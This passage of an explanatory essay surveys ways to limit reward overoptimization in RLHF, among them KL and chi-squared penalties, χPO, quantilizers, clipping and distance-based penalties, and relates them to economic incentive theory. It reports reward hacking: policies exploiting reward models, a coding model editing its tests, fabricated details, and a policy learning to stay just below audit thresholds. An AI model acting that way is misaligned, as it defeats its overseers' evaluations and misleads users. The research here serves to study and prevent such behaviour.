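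When actions have lasting effects, a policy can act much like the base policy and still lead to very different states. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it in its actions, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's typical glucose level is far outside the healthy range.

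Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing action drift can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, whether the penalty uses KL, chi-squared or any similar divergence, and no matter how the designer scales it. The proof uses a problem with four states, two where the proxy and true rewards agree and two where they are opposite. The agent can move permanently from the conflicting state with high true reward to the one with high proxy reward.

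For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the base policy makes this move with probability 0.001 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, it spends 5% of its discounted time in each conflicting state. Doubling the probability to 0.002 shifts this to about 3.3% in the good state and 6.7% in the bad one. The change adds only 0.0004 nats per step while the agent is in the good state and nothing after it leaves, but the gain in proxy reward continues at every later step. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues benefited in the same way from a change that added to the divergence mainly at the start.

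For a chatbot that answers one prompt, drift in states and actions equals drift in responses, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. The distinction would matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that KL is still weak against heavy tails when it is measured over occupancy.

Occupancy measures are also hard to compare. A developer can calculate the probability of a single response under both policies, but usually has no formula for how often an agent visits a state. Laidlaw's team therefore trained a discriminator network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. Its output estimates log w, where w is the ratio of the two occupancy measures. The chi-squared penalty depends on the exponential of that estimate, so overestimating log w by 1 makes the estimated ratio 2.7 times too large.

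### Five tests of the penalties

The researchers compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation, RLHF and a simple gridworld. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost. In the gridworld, a robot is meant to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For RLHF, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

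| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
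| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose simulation, penalizing divergence in actions alone left the policy about as good as the base policy, while including states brought it close to a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from including states, which added 24.5, while switching from KL to chi-squared divergence added 1.3.

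In RLHF, the median result with chi-squared divergence was 0.13 better than with KL. That difference is small compared with the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, but the chi-squared results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The team did not train an RLHF policy directly on the larger reward model because they found that a policy could exploit that model too with enough optimization.

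These figures use the best coefficient for each penalty, and choosing it required the true reward. A designer without the true reward might do considerably worse. In the researchers' plots of results across coefficients, the chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range than KL on actions. That may be more useful in practice than slightly better results at the best coefficient.

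Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, where a stricter penalty than KL kept the gold score from collapsing.

### When preference data are thin

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached chi-squared divergence from a different problem. They studied training on a fixed set of human comparisons, where a reward model can be wrong simply because the data contain few examples of some responses. If ε² is the model's mean squared error under the reference policy, its average absolute error under a new policy is at most

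√((1 + χ²) · ε²).

Chi-squared divergence measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. KL divergence does not, because it can stay small while the policy concentrates on responses that the data barely cover.

They illustrate this with four possible responses and n comparisons. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n). One of them is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and the other is worthless. The fourth response is common and also worthless. The reward model captures everything except which rare response is excellent.

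With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward model may be wrong. If it is, the KL-penalized optimum with λ = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Raising λ helps, but if it is too large, the policy gives the common worthless response too often. Even with the best λ, about 0.15, the policy gives the safe response only 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues' proposed method would give it 99.4% of the time at λ = 0.05. In a more elaborate version of the example, they prove that no KL coefficient works well.

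Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats λ log w as each response's score, χPO uses

λ(w + log w)

instead. This corresponds to a penalty of λ times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero, and the formula that links policy to reward then no longer holds.

If a response becomes 100 times as likely, its DPO score is 4.6λ and its χPO score is 104.6λ. χPO can therefore represent a strong preference with a smaller change in the probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal χPO policy makes a response at most roughly 1 + R/λ times as likely, compared with up to about exp(R/λ) times under a KL penalty. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

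The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy a developer might have wanted. With a suitable λ, χPO's true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most a multiple of

√((1 + χ²)/n),

where χ² is the other policy's divergence from the reference policy. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, whatever the reward model gets wrong elsewhere. For DPO, the data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

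The guarantee makes two demanding assumptions, that the model can represent the ideal policy and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee under a more general model of preferences. The multiple also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and a range of 5 contributes a factor of 22,000. Finding the best λ from the data remains an open problem. The true reward in this analysis is whatever determines the labelers' choices, so if labelers consistently prefer a confident tone to an accurate answer, neither more data nor a stricter penalty will correct for that preference.

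Huang's team compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline:

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

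At the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the variation between seeds. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or λ is too small. This is partly because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same λ restrains it more, and its KL divergence was much lower. The test shows that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen λ, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO. χPO also did not fully prevent overoptimization, since its win rate at λ = 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

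### Quantilizers

A ratio cap is the strictest of the three constraints. Its best-known form is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and the quantilizer never chooses the others.

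No policy with a ratio cap of 1/q can earn more proxy reward than the quantilizer, which already raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions as far as the cap allows. The cap also ensures that, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The designer does not need to know what the harm is or how it relates to the proxy reward.

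Best-of-n sampling limits the damage in the same way, since it can't make any response more than n times as likely. With the t⁻³ tail, best-of-1,000 raised the average error by 12. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would raise it by 13.5, the largest increase possible under the same 1,000-fold cap.

The protection depends on how safe the reference policy is. If that policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one in every thousand. A larger q reduces that risk, but the agent then improves less on ordinary behaviour. For an agent that makes many decisions, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence. If each of ten decisions could separately become twice as likely as under the reference policy, some sequences would become 1,024 times as likely.

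Limiting harm also does not ensure an improvement. Quantilizing amounts to keeping only outcomes above a threshold, which is the selection Kwa and colleagues analyzed in their Theorem 5. In the earlier example with a t⁻³ error, a quantilizer with q of about 0.001 would raise the true reward by only 0.3, less than a third of the gain from milder selection. The choice of q therefore still matters, because making it smaller can reduce true reward long before it causes a disaster.

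### Bounding the reward

Designers can also change the reward instead of the constraint, for example by clipping it to a fixed range. If the errors in the t⁻³ example were capped at 10, a policy that produced the maximum error 1% of the time would raise the average error by 0.085 instead of 15.

Kwa and colleagues object that clipping can misstate the goal when the extreme values are real, as with their stock-trading agent. Clipping can also make such an agent prefer a losing strategy. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 500 on the other day, for an average loss of about 3 a day. If the designer clips daily rewards to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn an average of 1.88 a day, and the agent will prefer it. Compressing large values instead of cutting them off would preserve the order of single outcomes, but it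 could still reverse a comparison between averages.

Kwa's team warn that clipping could introduce errors in RLHF as well, because the rewards that Ziegler and colleagues used had no upper or lower limit. If a reward model scores two responses 6 and 9, the second may well be better, but clipping at 5 would give both the same score.

Clipping also doesn't remove moderate errors, such as the rare exploit in the pass/fail example, which never received a reward above 1. Because a bounded reward limits only the size of each error, it works best with a limit on drift, which restricts how common the errors can become.

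### Penalizing unusual responses

The constraints so far depend on how much a response's probability has changed, regardless of its content. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes responses that have unusual representations in the reward model.

The reward model InfoRM converts each response into a short list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. Training favors lists that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they retain about the text. This information bottleneck should make the model less likely to rely on irrelevant features such as length. Like an ensemble of reward models, InfoRM is meant to reduce errors in the reward before optimization begins.

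The team then looked at where responses fall in this compressed space. They fitted a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to the lists for the starting model's responses, and measured the distance of a new response's list s from them:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to how much the starting model's responses normally vary in that direction. If one number usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, and the two vary independently, a change of 1 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. For all four language models the team studied, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from the mean than other responses. The team therefore subtracts γD from each response's reward during training, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

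Unlike a KL or chi-squared penalty, this penalty depends on the content of a response, so it can treat an exploit and a correct solution differently even if both were equally rare and earned the same reward. If the reward grows no faster than the distance, a large enough γ makes the penalty outweigh the reward for every extreme response, whereas no KL coefficient is large enough to do this for a heavy-tailed reward.

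The method depends on exploits looking unusual. An exploit that the starting model already uses often, or one that resembles a good answer in the compressed space, would receive little penalty. The compression also keeps whatever predicts the labelers' choices, including their mistaken ones. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty does not preserve variety. Each response has a fixed deduction, so the optimal policy would write only the response with the highest remaining score.

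The fairest test of the distance penalty compares it with a KL penalty using the same InfoRM reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The table shows how often the policy with the distance penalty won and lost for three of the four models. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
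|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |

The distance penalty did much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness and slightly better on harmlessness. Compared with training Llama 2 on InfoRM without any penalty, adding the distance penalty made little difference to helpfulness, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses, so the large helpfulness gap in the table mostly reflects gains that the KL penalty had prevented. On harmlessness, adding it gave 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses, so some restraint was clearly useful there.

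Miao and colleagues also use the distances to monitor training. They flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution fitted to the starting model's responses. A rising share of flagged responses suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the reward, and developers can use it to choose γ or decide when to stop. This does not require the true reward, whereas finding the best coefficients in the other experiments did. But GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses that motivated the method and judged the final comparisons, so it could have missed the same exploits both times.

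## What the results imply for the economists' advice to weaken incentives

Economists have long advised employers to make pay depend only slightly, or not at all, on a flawed performance measure. A larger KL penalty similarly weakens a reward's influence on a policy. The overoptimization experiments support part of the economists' advice, but some of their reasons for it do not apply to language models.

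### Why a fixed wage can be best

The best-known argument for weakening incentives comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when the standard theory predicted much more pay for performance. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some of them better than others. One example was the debate over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

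Suppose an employer can measure one task but not the other. If the measure has no noise, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 and each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best bonus is 0.5. If the other teaching is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5, so the employer should discourage test preparation. When the two tasks make each other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁. If the worker dislikes risk,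 noise in the measure makes the best bonus smaller.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which even a tiny bonus does harm. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without any incentive, and cares only about the total, not how the hours are divided. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will divide them as the homeowner asks. Under any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

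### A bonus tied to a distorted measure

A measure can also reward things that have no value. Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. George Baker analyzed such measures in 1992 and found that employers should offer weaker incentives than standard theory suggested. Robert Gibbons surveyed the research in *Incentives in Organizations* (1998) and set out a simple model in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001).

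In that model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities. Let a be the list of efforts, f the value of a unit of each, and g the amount that each adds to the measured score. The total value is f·a (each effort multiplied by its value, then added up), and the score is g·a. Effort costs the worker a·a/2. If the bonus is b per point, the worker maximizes

b(g·a) − a·a/2,

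which leads to efforts of a = bg. The surplus, meaning the value produced minus the cost of effort, is then

b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2.

This is a parabola. It peaks at b\* = f·g / g·g and returns to zero at twice that bonus.

For example, suppose a writer divides effort between research and padding. A unit of research adds 1 to the value of an article and 1 to its score. A unit of padding adds nothing to the value but 2 to the score. Then f·g is 1, g·g is 5, and the best bonus is 0.2.

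| Bonus | Research | Padding | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Gibbons writes the best bonus as (|f|/|g|) · cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors and θ is the angle between them. The first factor only corrects for scale. If every score doubles, the best bonus halves and nothing else changes. Similarly, doubling both a reward model's scores and λ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a λ that is large enough for one reward model may be too small for another.

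At b\*, the surplus is |f|² cos²θ / 2. An employer who could pay for value directly would get |f|²/2, so a distorted measure yields at most cos²θ times that. The fraction is 75% at an angle of 30°, 50% at 45° and 25% at 60°. In the writer's case it is 20%.

### The same parabola for a different reason

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), is also a parabola, with the distance d from the reference policy in place of the bonus. In both cases, half the best value gives 75% of the maximum gain, and twice the best value gives no gain.

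The KL penalty can even play the same mathematical role as the cost of effort. Suppose the features of a response, such as its length and its level of detail, are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation 1. Shifting their averages by a list a then has a KL divergence of a·a/2. If the proxy reward is g·a, the policy maximizes

g·a − λ(a·a/2).

Dividing by λ gives the worker's objective with b = 1/λ. In this setting, doubling λ is the same as halving a worker's bonus.

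But the two curves fall for different reasons. In the table, every increase in the bonus makes the articles more valuable. The surplus falls only because the writer's extra effort costs more than the value it adds, and the employer bears that cost because it must pay enough for the writer to accept the job. In the experiments, the true reward itself fell, before anyone subtracted a cost. Without the cost of effort, the economists' model would imply making the bonus as large as possible whenever f·g is positive, because a larger bonus would always produce more value.

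The case for moderation in language models therefore needs another reason for true reward to fall. One is that a feature can be useful up to a point but harmful in excess, as length was in the earlier example when answers became too long. If the true reward is f·a − c(a·a)/2, where c describes how quickly extreme responses get worse, it is again a parabola in 1/λ, with its peak at 1/λ = f·g / (c · g·g). An employer can see at least part of the cost of effort in the wages it has to pay, but a developer who sees only the proxy reward has no comparable evidence about c.

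Reward models also improve differently from the measures in the economic model, where a better measure has a smaller angle and so value rises faster from the start. When Gao and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, larger reward models had the same α and a smaller β, so true reward began to fall later but initially rose no faster.

### Moderation does not raise the curve

Changing the bonus does not change the angle between f and g. A moderate bonus gets the most out of a bad measure, but even that may be small. Similarly, in the early-stopping result, changing λ moved the policy along the reward–KL frontier without raising the frontier.

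A larger λ weakens the influence of the true reward and the error equally, so the reward stays just as distorted. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training.

An experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. They treat the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator, and define *rent* as proxy reward that a gold reward does not support, with both rewards on a common scale. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against a Qwen and a Llama reward model. Both reward models chose the better response in 79.8% of held-out comparisons, and the main runs all used λ = 0.005. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward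 was rent.

The two reward models led to very different behaviour. The researchers asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
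| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate and were used with the same penalty, but they were not equally useful as rewards. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, whether or not they were true. The Llama model gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent, such as explanations of how to look up an answer. A higher λ might have reduced either problem, but the reward model determined which one appeared.

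### Choosing the bonus requires knowledge of the goal

The formula for the best bonus, f·g / g·g, depends on how each activity affects the true value (f) and the score (g). An employer who knows only the scoring rule can work out g·g but not f·g. Gibbons assumes for simplicity that nobody observes the worker's total contribution, but setting the right bonus still requires knowing how effort contributes to it.

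A high correlation between the score and the goal is not enough, because a good measure must induce valuable actions. Gibbons illustrates this point of Baker's with a company division's earnings and the parent firm's stock price. The two may be closely correlated because the business cycle can move both. But the stock price also reflects long-term investments, which a manager paid for current earnings has a reason to neglect. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes measures by their distortion and risk, and treats many incentive design problems as trade-offs between the two.

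Differences between prompts could mislead a developer in the same way as the business cycle. If easy prompts lead to both better responses and higher scores, a reward model's scores could correlate highly with quality across a dataset even if they do not distinguish good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. The policy does not choose its prompts, so training on that reward would not improve its responses. The correlation between score and quality among responses to the same prompt is more informative.

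A few measurements of true reward may be enough to find a reasonable stopping point. Suppose people judge two lightly trained policies and find a gain in true reward of 0.9 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and 1.6 at 4 nats. If the curve is a parabola in d, then α is 1, β is 0.1, and the peak is at 25 nats. If the second gain had been 1.5, the estimated peak would be at only about 12 nats. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, but the top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping at the wrong one of these two peaks would lose less than a fifth of the possible gain. The larger risk is that the curve is not a parabola, or that the people judging the policies make the same mistakes as the reward model.

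### When a weak incentive has a large effect

In the distorted-measure model, weak incentives are safe because behaviour changes in proportion to the bonus. If the bonus falls by 90%, so does effort on every activity, including the useless ones. An employer can start with a tiny bonus and be confident that little will change.

Heavy-tailed errors remove this assurance. In the earlier example with a t⁻³ tail, a policy only 0.0003 nats from the reference policy had an average error 15 higher. Even a KL budget this small does not guarantee a small increase in average error, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, not how large the errors in those responses are.

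The contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model reacts just as abruptly to a small bonus. Suppose he will work ten hours, and the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours spent on detail and the hours spent on speed. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each, and the job is worth 5. A bonus of one cent for speed moves all ten hours to speed, and the job is worth nothing. In both cases, weakening the incentive without removing it does not make it safe.

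The two cases differ in important ways, however. The contractor will certainly neglect the details, but Kwa and colleagues proved only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. The contractor's work also becomes worthless, while such a policy may do about as well as the reference policy. Finally, a homeowner who pays a fixed wage still gets a good job, but a developer who removes the reward entirely is left with the reference policy. A developer worried about heavy tails would usually do better to clip the reward or use a stricter constraint than KL.

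Behaviour can change abruptly with bounded rewards too. In the earlier coding example with a rare exploit, reducing λ from 0.2 to 0.1 is equivalent to doubling the bonus. A worker in the distorted-measure model would respond by doubling every effort, but the policy's use of the exploit rose from 13% to 96%.

### What a trained policy has instead of effort

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that mechanisms such as pay for performance are hard to apply to AI agents, which arguably lack the self-interest these mechanisms rely on. This is a serious objection to paying a deployed agent, but it matters less for training, where the reward is an input to an algorithm that changes the policy's parameters. The reward can shape behaviour whether or not the policy has self-interest, and λ still controls the strength of this effect.

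The economists' models favor weak incentives partly because workers dislike pay that depends on luck. A policy has no such aversion to risk, because training maximizes average reward. Noise with mean zero therefore does not change the optimal policy, although Zhang and colleagues found that heavy-tailed noise could still disrupt training. Of Baker's two properties, distortion thus matters much more than risk for a language model. A reward model's mistake about a particular response is distortion rather than luck, because the policy can get the same undeserved reward every time it writes that response.

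Effort is harder to dismiss because a policy, though it does not get tired, can face limits that make different goals compete, such as a maximum response length or a KL budget. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory of multitask jobs to AI by assuming that the agent divides a fixed total of resources among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation, with weight s, and the designers' own goal, with weight 1 − s. They prove that whenever s is above zero, the agent puts too few resources into the aspects that the evaluation omits, at least if extra resources improve every aspect in the same way.

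Suppose the designers value accuracy and clarity equally, the evaluation rewards only accuracy, with the same weight the designers give it, and each aspect of quality is the square root of the resources spent on it. With s = 0, the agent splits its resources evenly and total quality is 1.41. With s = 0.5, accuracy gets 80% of the resources and total quality falls to 1.34. With s = 0.9, accuracy gets 99% and total quality falls to 1.09.

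In this model, weakening the evaluation always helps, and ignoring it is best. This supports moderation much more strongly than the distorted-measure model does, but it follows from the assumption that an agent free of the evaluation would pursue exactly what its designers want. If that were true of the reference policy, there would be no reason to train it on a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the weaker assumption that workers enjoy some work for its own sake and will follow instructions about how to divide it.

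The reference policy is the nearest equivalent to this unpaid work, so the value of weak incentives depends on how good that policy already is. Weak training may be enough for a model that already writes decent summaries, but a model that solves a coding task once in 1,000 attempts will still nearly always fail after it.

Weak incentives can also reduce what a model learns. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) studies developers who train a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays, using a loss function that weights false positives and false negatives differently. These weights correctly influence the system's advice, but they can also weaken its incentive to learn and so worsen results on the goal they were meant to serve. Although the weights are not a KL penalty, they show a harm that the parabola model omits because it treats the worker's abilities as fixed.

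Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly. If a fifth of pairs interact and developers check one thing per tool, they cover 10 of 19 aspects of quality with 10 tools, but only 100 of 1,090 with 100 tools. The multitask argument then implies that incentives should become weaker. But the calculation counts every interaction equally. If a few aspects account for most of the value and the evaluation covers those, the distortion can stay small even as the share of aspects covered falls towards zero.

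### The case for moderation

The experiments by Wang and colleagues offer some direct support for moderating incentives. Although much of the gain in proxy reward was rent, the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The researchers attribute this plateau to the KL penalty. When they loosened the penalty to λ = 0.001, the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for λ = 0.01 and 0.05. They conclude that with a standard penalty, rent-seeking mostly transfers value and destroys little of it.

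This evidence is limited. The run with the looser penalty was exploratory, and the researchers ran the two stronger penalties with only one seed each. Losses in their experiments ranged up to 0.10 standard deviations, so some runs at the standard setting lost more than the one with the looser penalty. The prompts for measuring the gold reward also rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so a policy could invent details about almost every nonexistent company without much effect on its average gold reward.

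Calling the rent a transfer is also misleading for a language model. A firm's owners gain what others lose when it extracts rent from a regulator, whereas nobody gains when a policy earns undeserved reward. The moderate penalty may have prevented a large loss, but about half of the apparent improvement was still worthless.

### The economists' other remedies

Holmstrom and Milgrom saw other remedies besides weaker incentives. They recommended considering all the ways an employer can influence a worker, including how it divides work into jobs. In their model of job design, the employer puts the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the hardest in another, with weaker ones, so the worker with strong incentives has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect.

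Some developers already make a similar distinction. The DAPO recipe omits the KL penalty for maths problems whose answers a program can check, while most RLHF on learned rewards keeps it. However, if the same model learns both kinds of task, training on one can change its behaviour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that employers cannot always separate tasks either, since a worker may be able to work faster by taking less care.

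Employers can also forbid activities that compete with the main job. An office can ban personal phone calls much more easily than it can limit them to 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such rules should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, because the employer cannot use strong performance pay to keep workers' attention on the job. The activities worth banning are those that tempt workers to spend too much time on them, even if other activities are less valuable. For a coding model, the equivalent would be to stop it from editing its tests. Unlike a larger λ, this removes an exploit without discouraging correct solutions, but developers have to know about the exploit first.

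Ownership is harder to apply to language models. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees can have strong short-term incentives because they also benefit from the long-term value of the business. A language model has no comparable stake in the consequences of its responses.

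The most direct remedy is a better measure. Manufacturers that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. Gibbons says that Lincoln Electric, known for its piece rates, bases about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In machine learning, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the design of a reward model as a game in which the designer moves first and anticipates the effects of optimization. The designer tries to choose a reward that leads to good results after optimization, even if it is not the most literal description of what users want.

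Wang and colleagues tested occasional audits. With probability p, an audit replaced a response's proxy reward with its gold reward and subtracted a fine of F times any rent above a tolerance. In the classic economic theory of deterrence, frequent small fines and rare large ones should work equally well if pF is the same. But in the experiment, raising p from 2% to 20% while keeping pF fixed increased the policy's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits.

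This does not necessarily mean that frequent punishment is a better deterrent. The average reward for a response is

proxy reward − p · rent − pF · (rent above the tolerance).

Keeping pF fixed leaves the last term unchanged, but raising p from 2% to 20% makes the second term ten times larger. The frequent audits therefore also gave the policy a more accurate reward on average, which alone could explain some of the improvement.

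The researchers also tried targeting audits at responses that one reward model scored much higher than another. They found a small excess of responses just below the audit threshold, a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits. Random audits worked just as well for the same number of audits, and they have no threshold to exploit.
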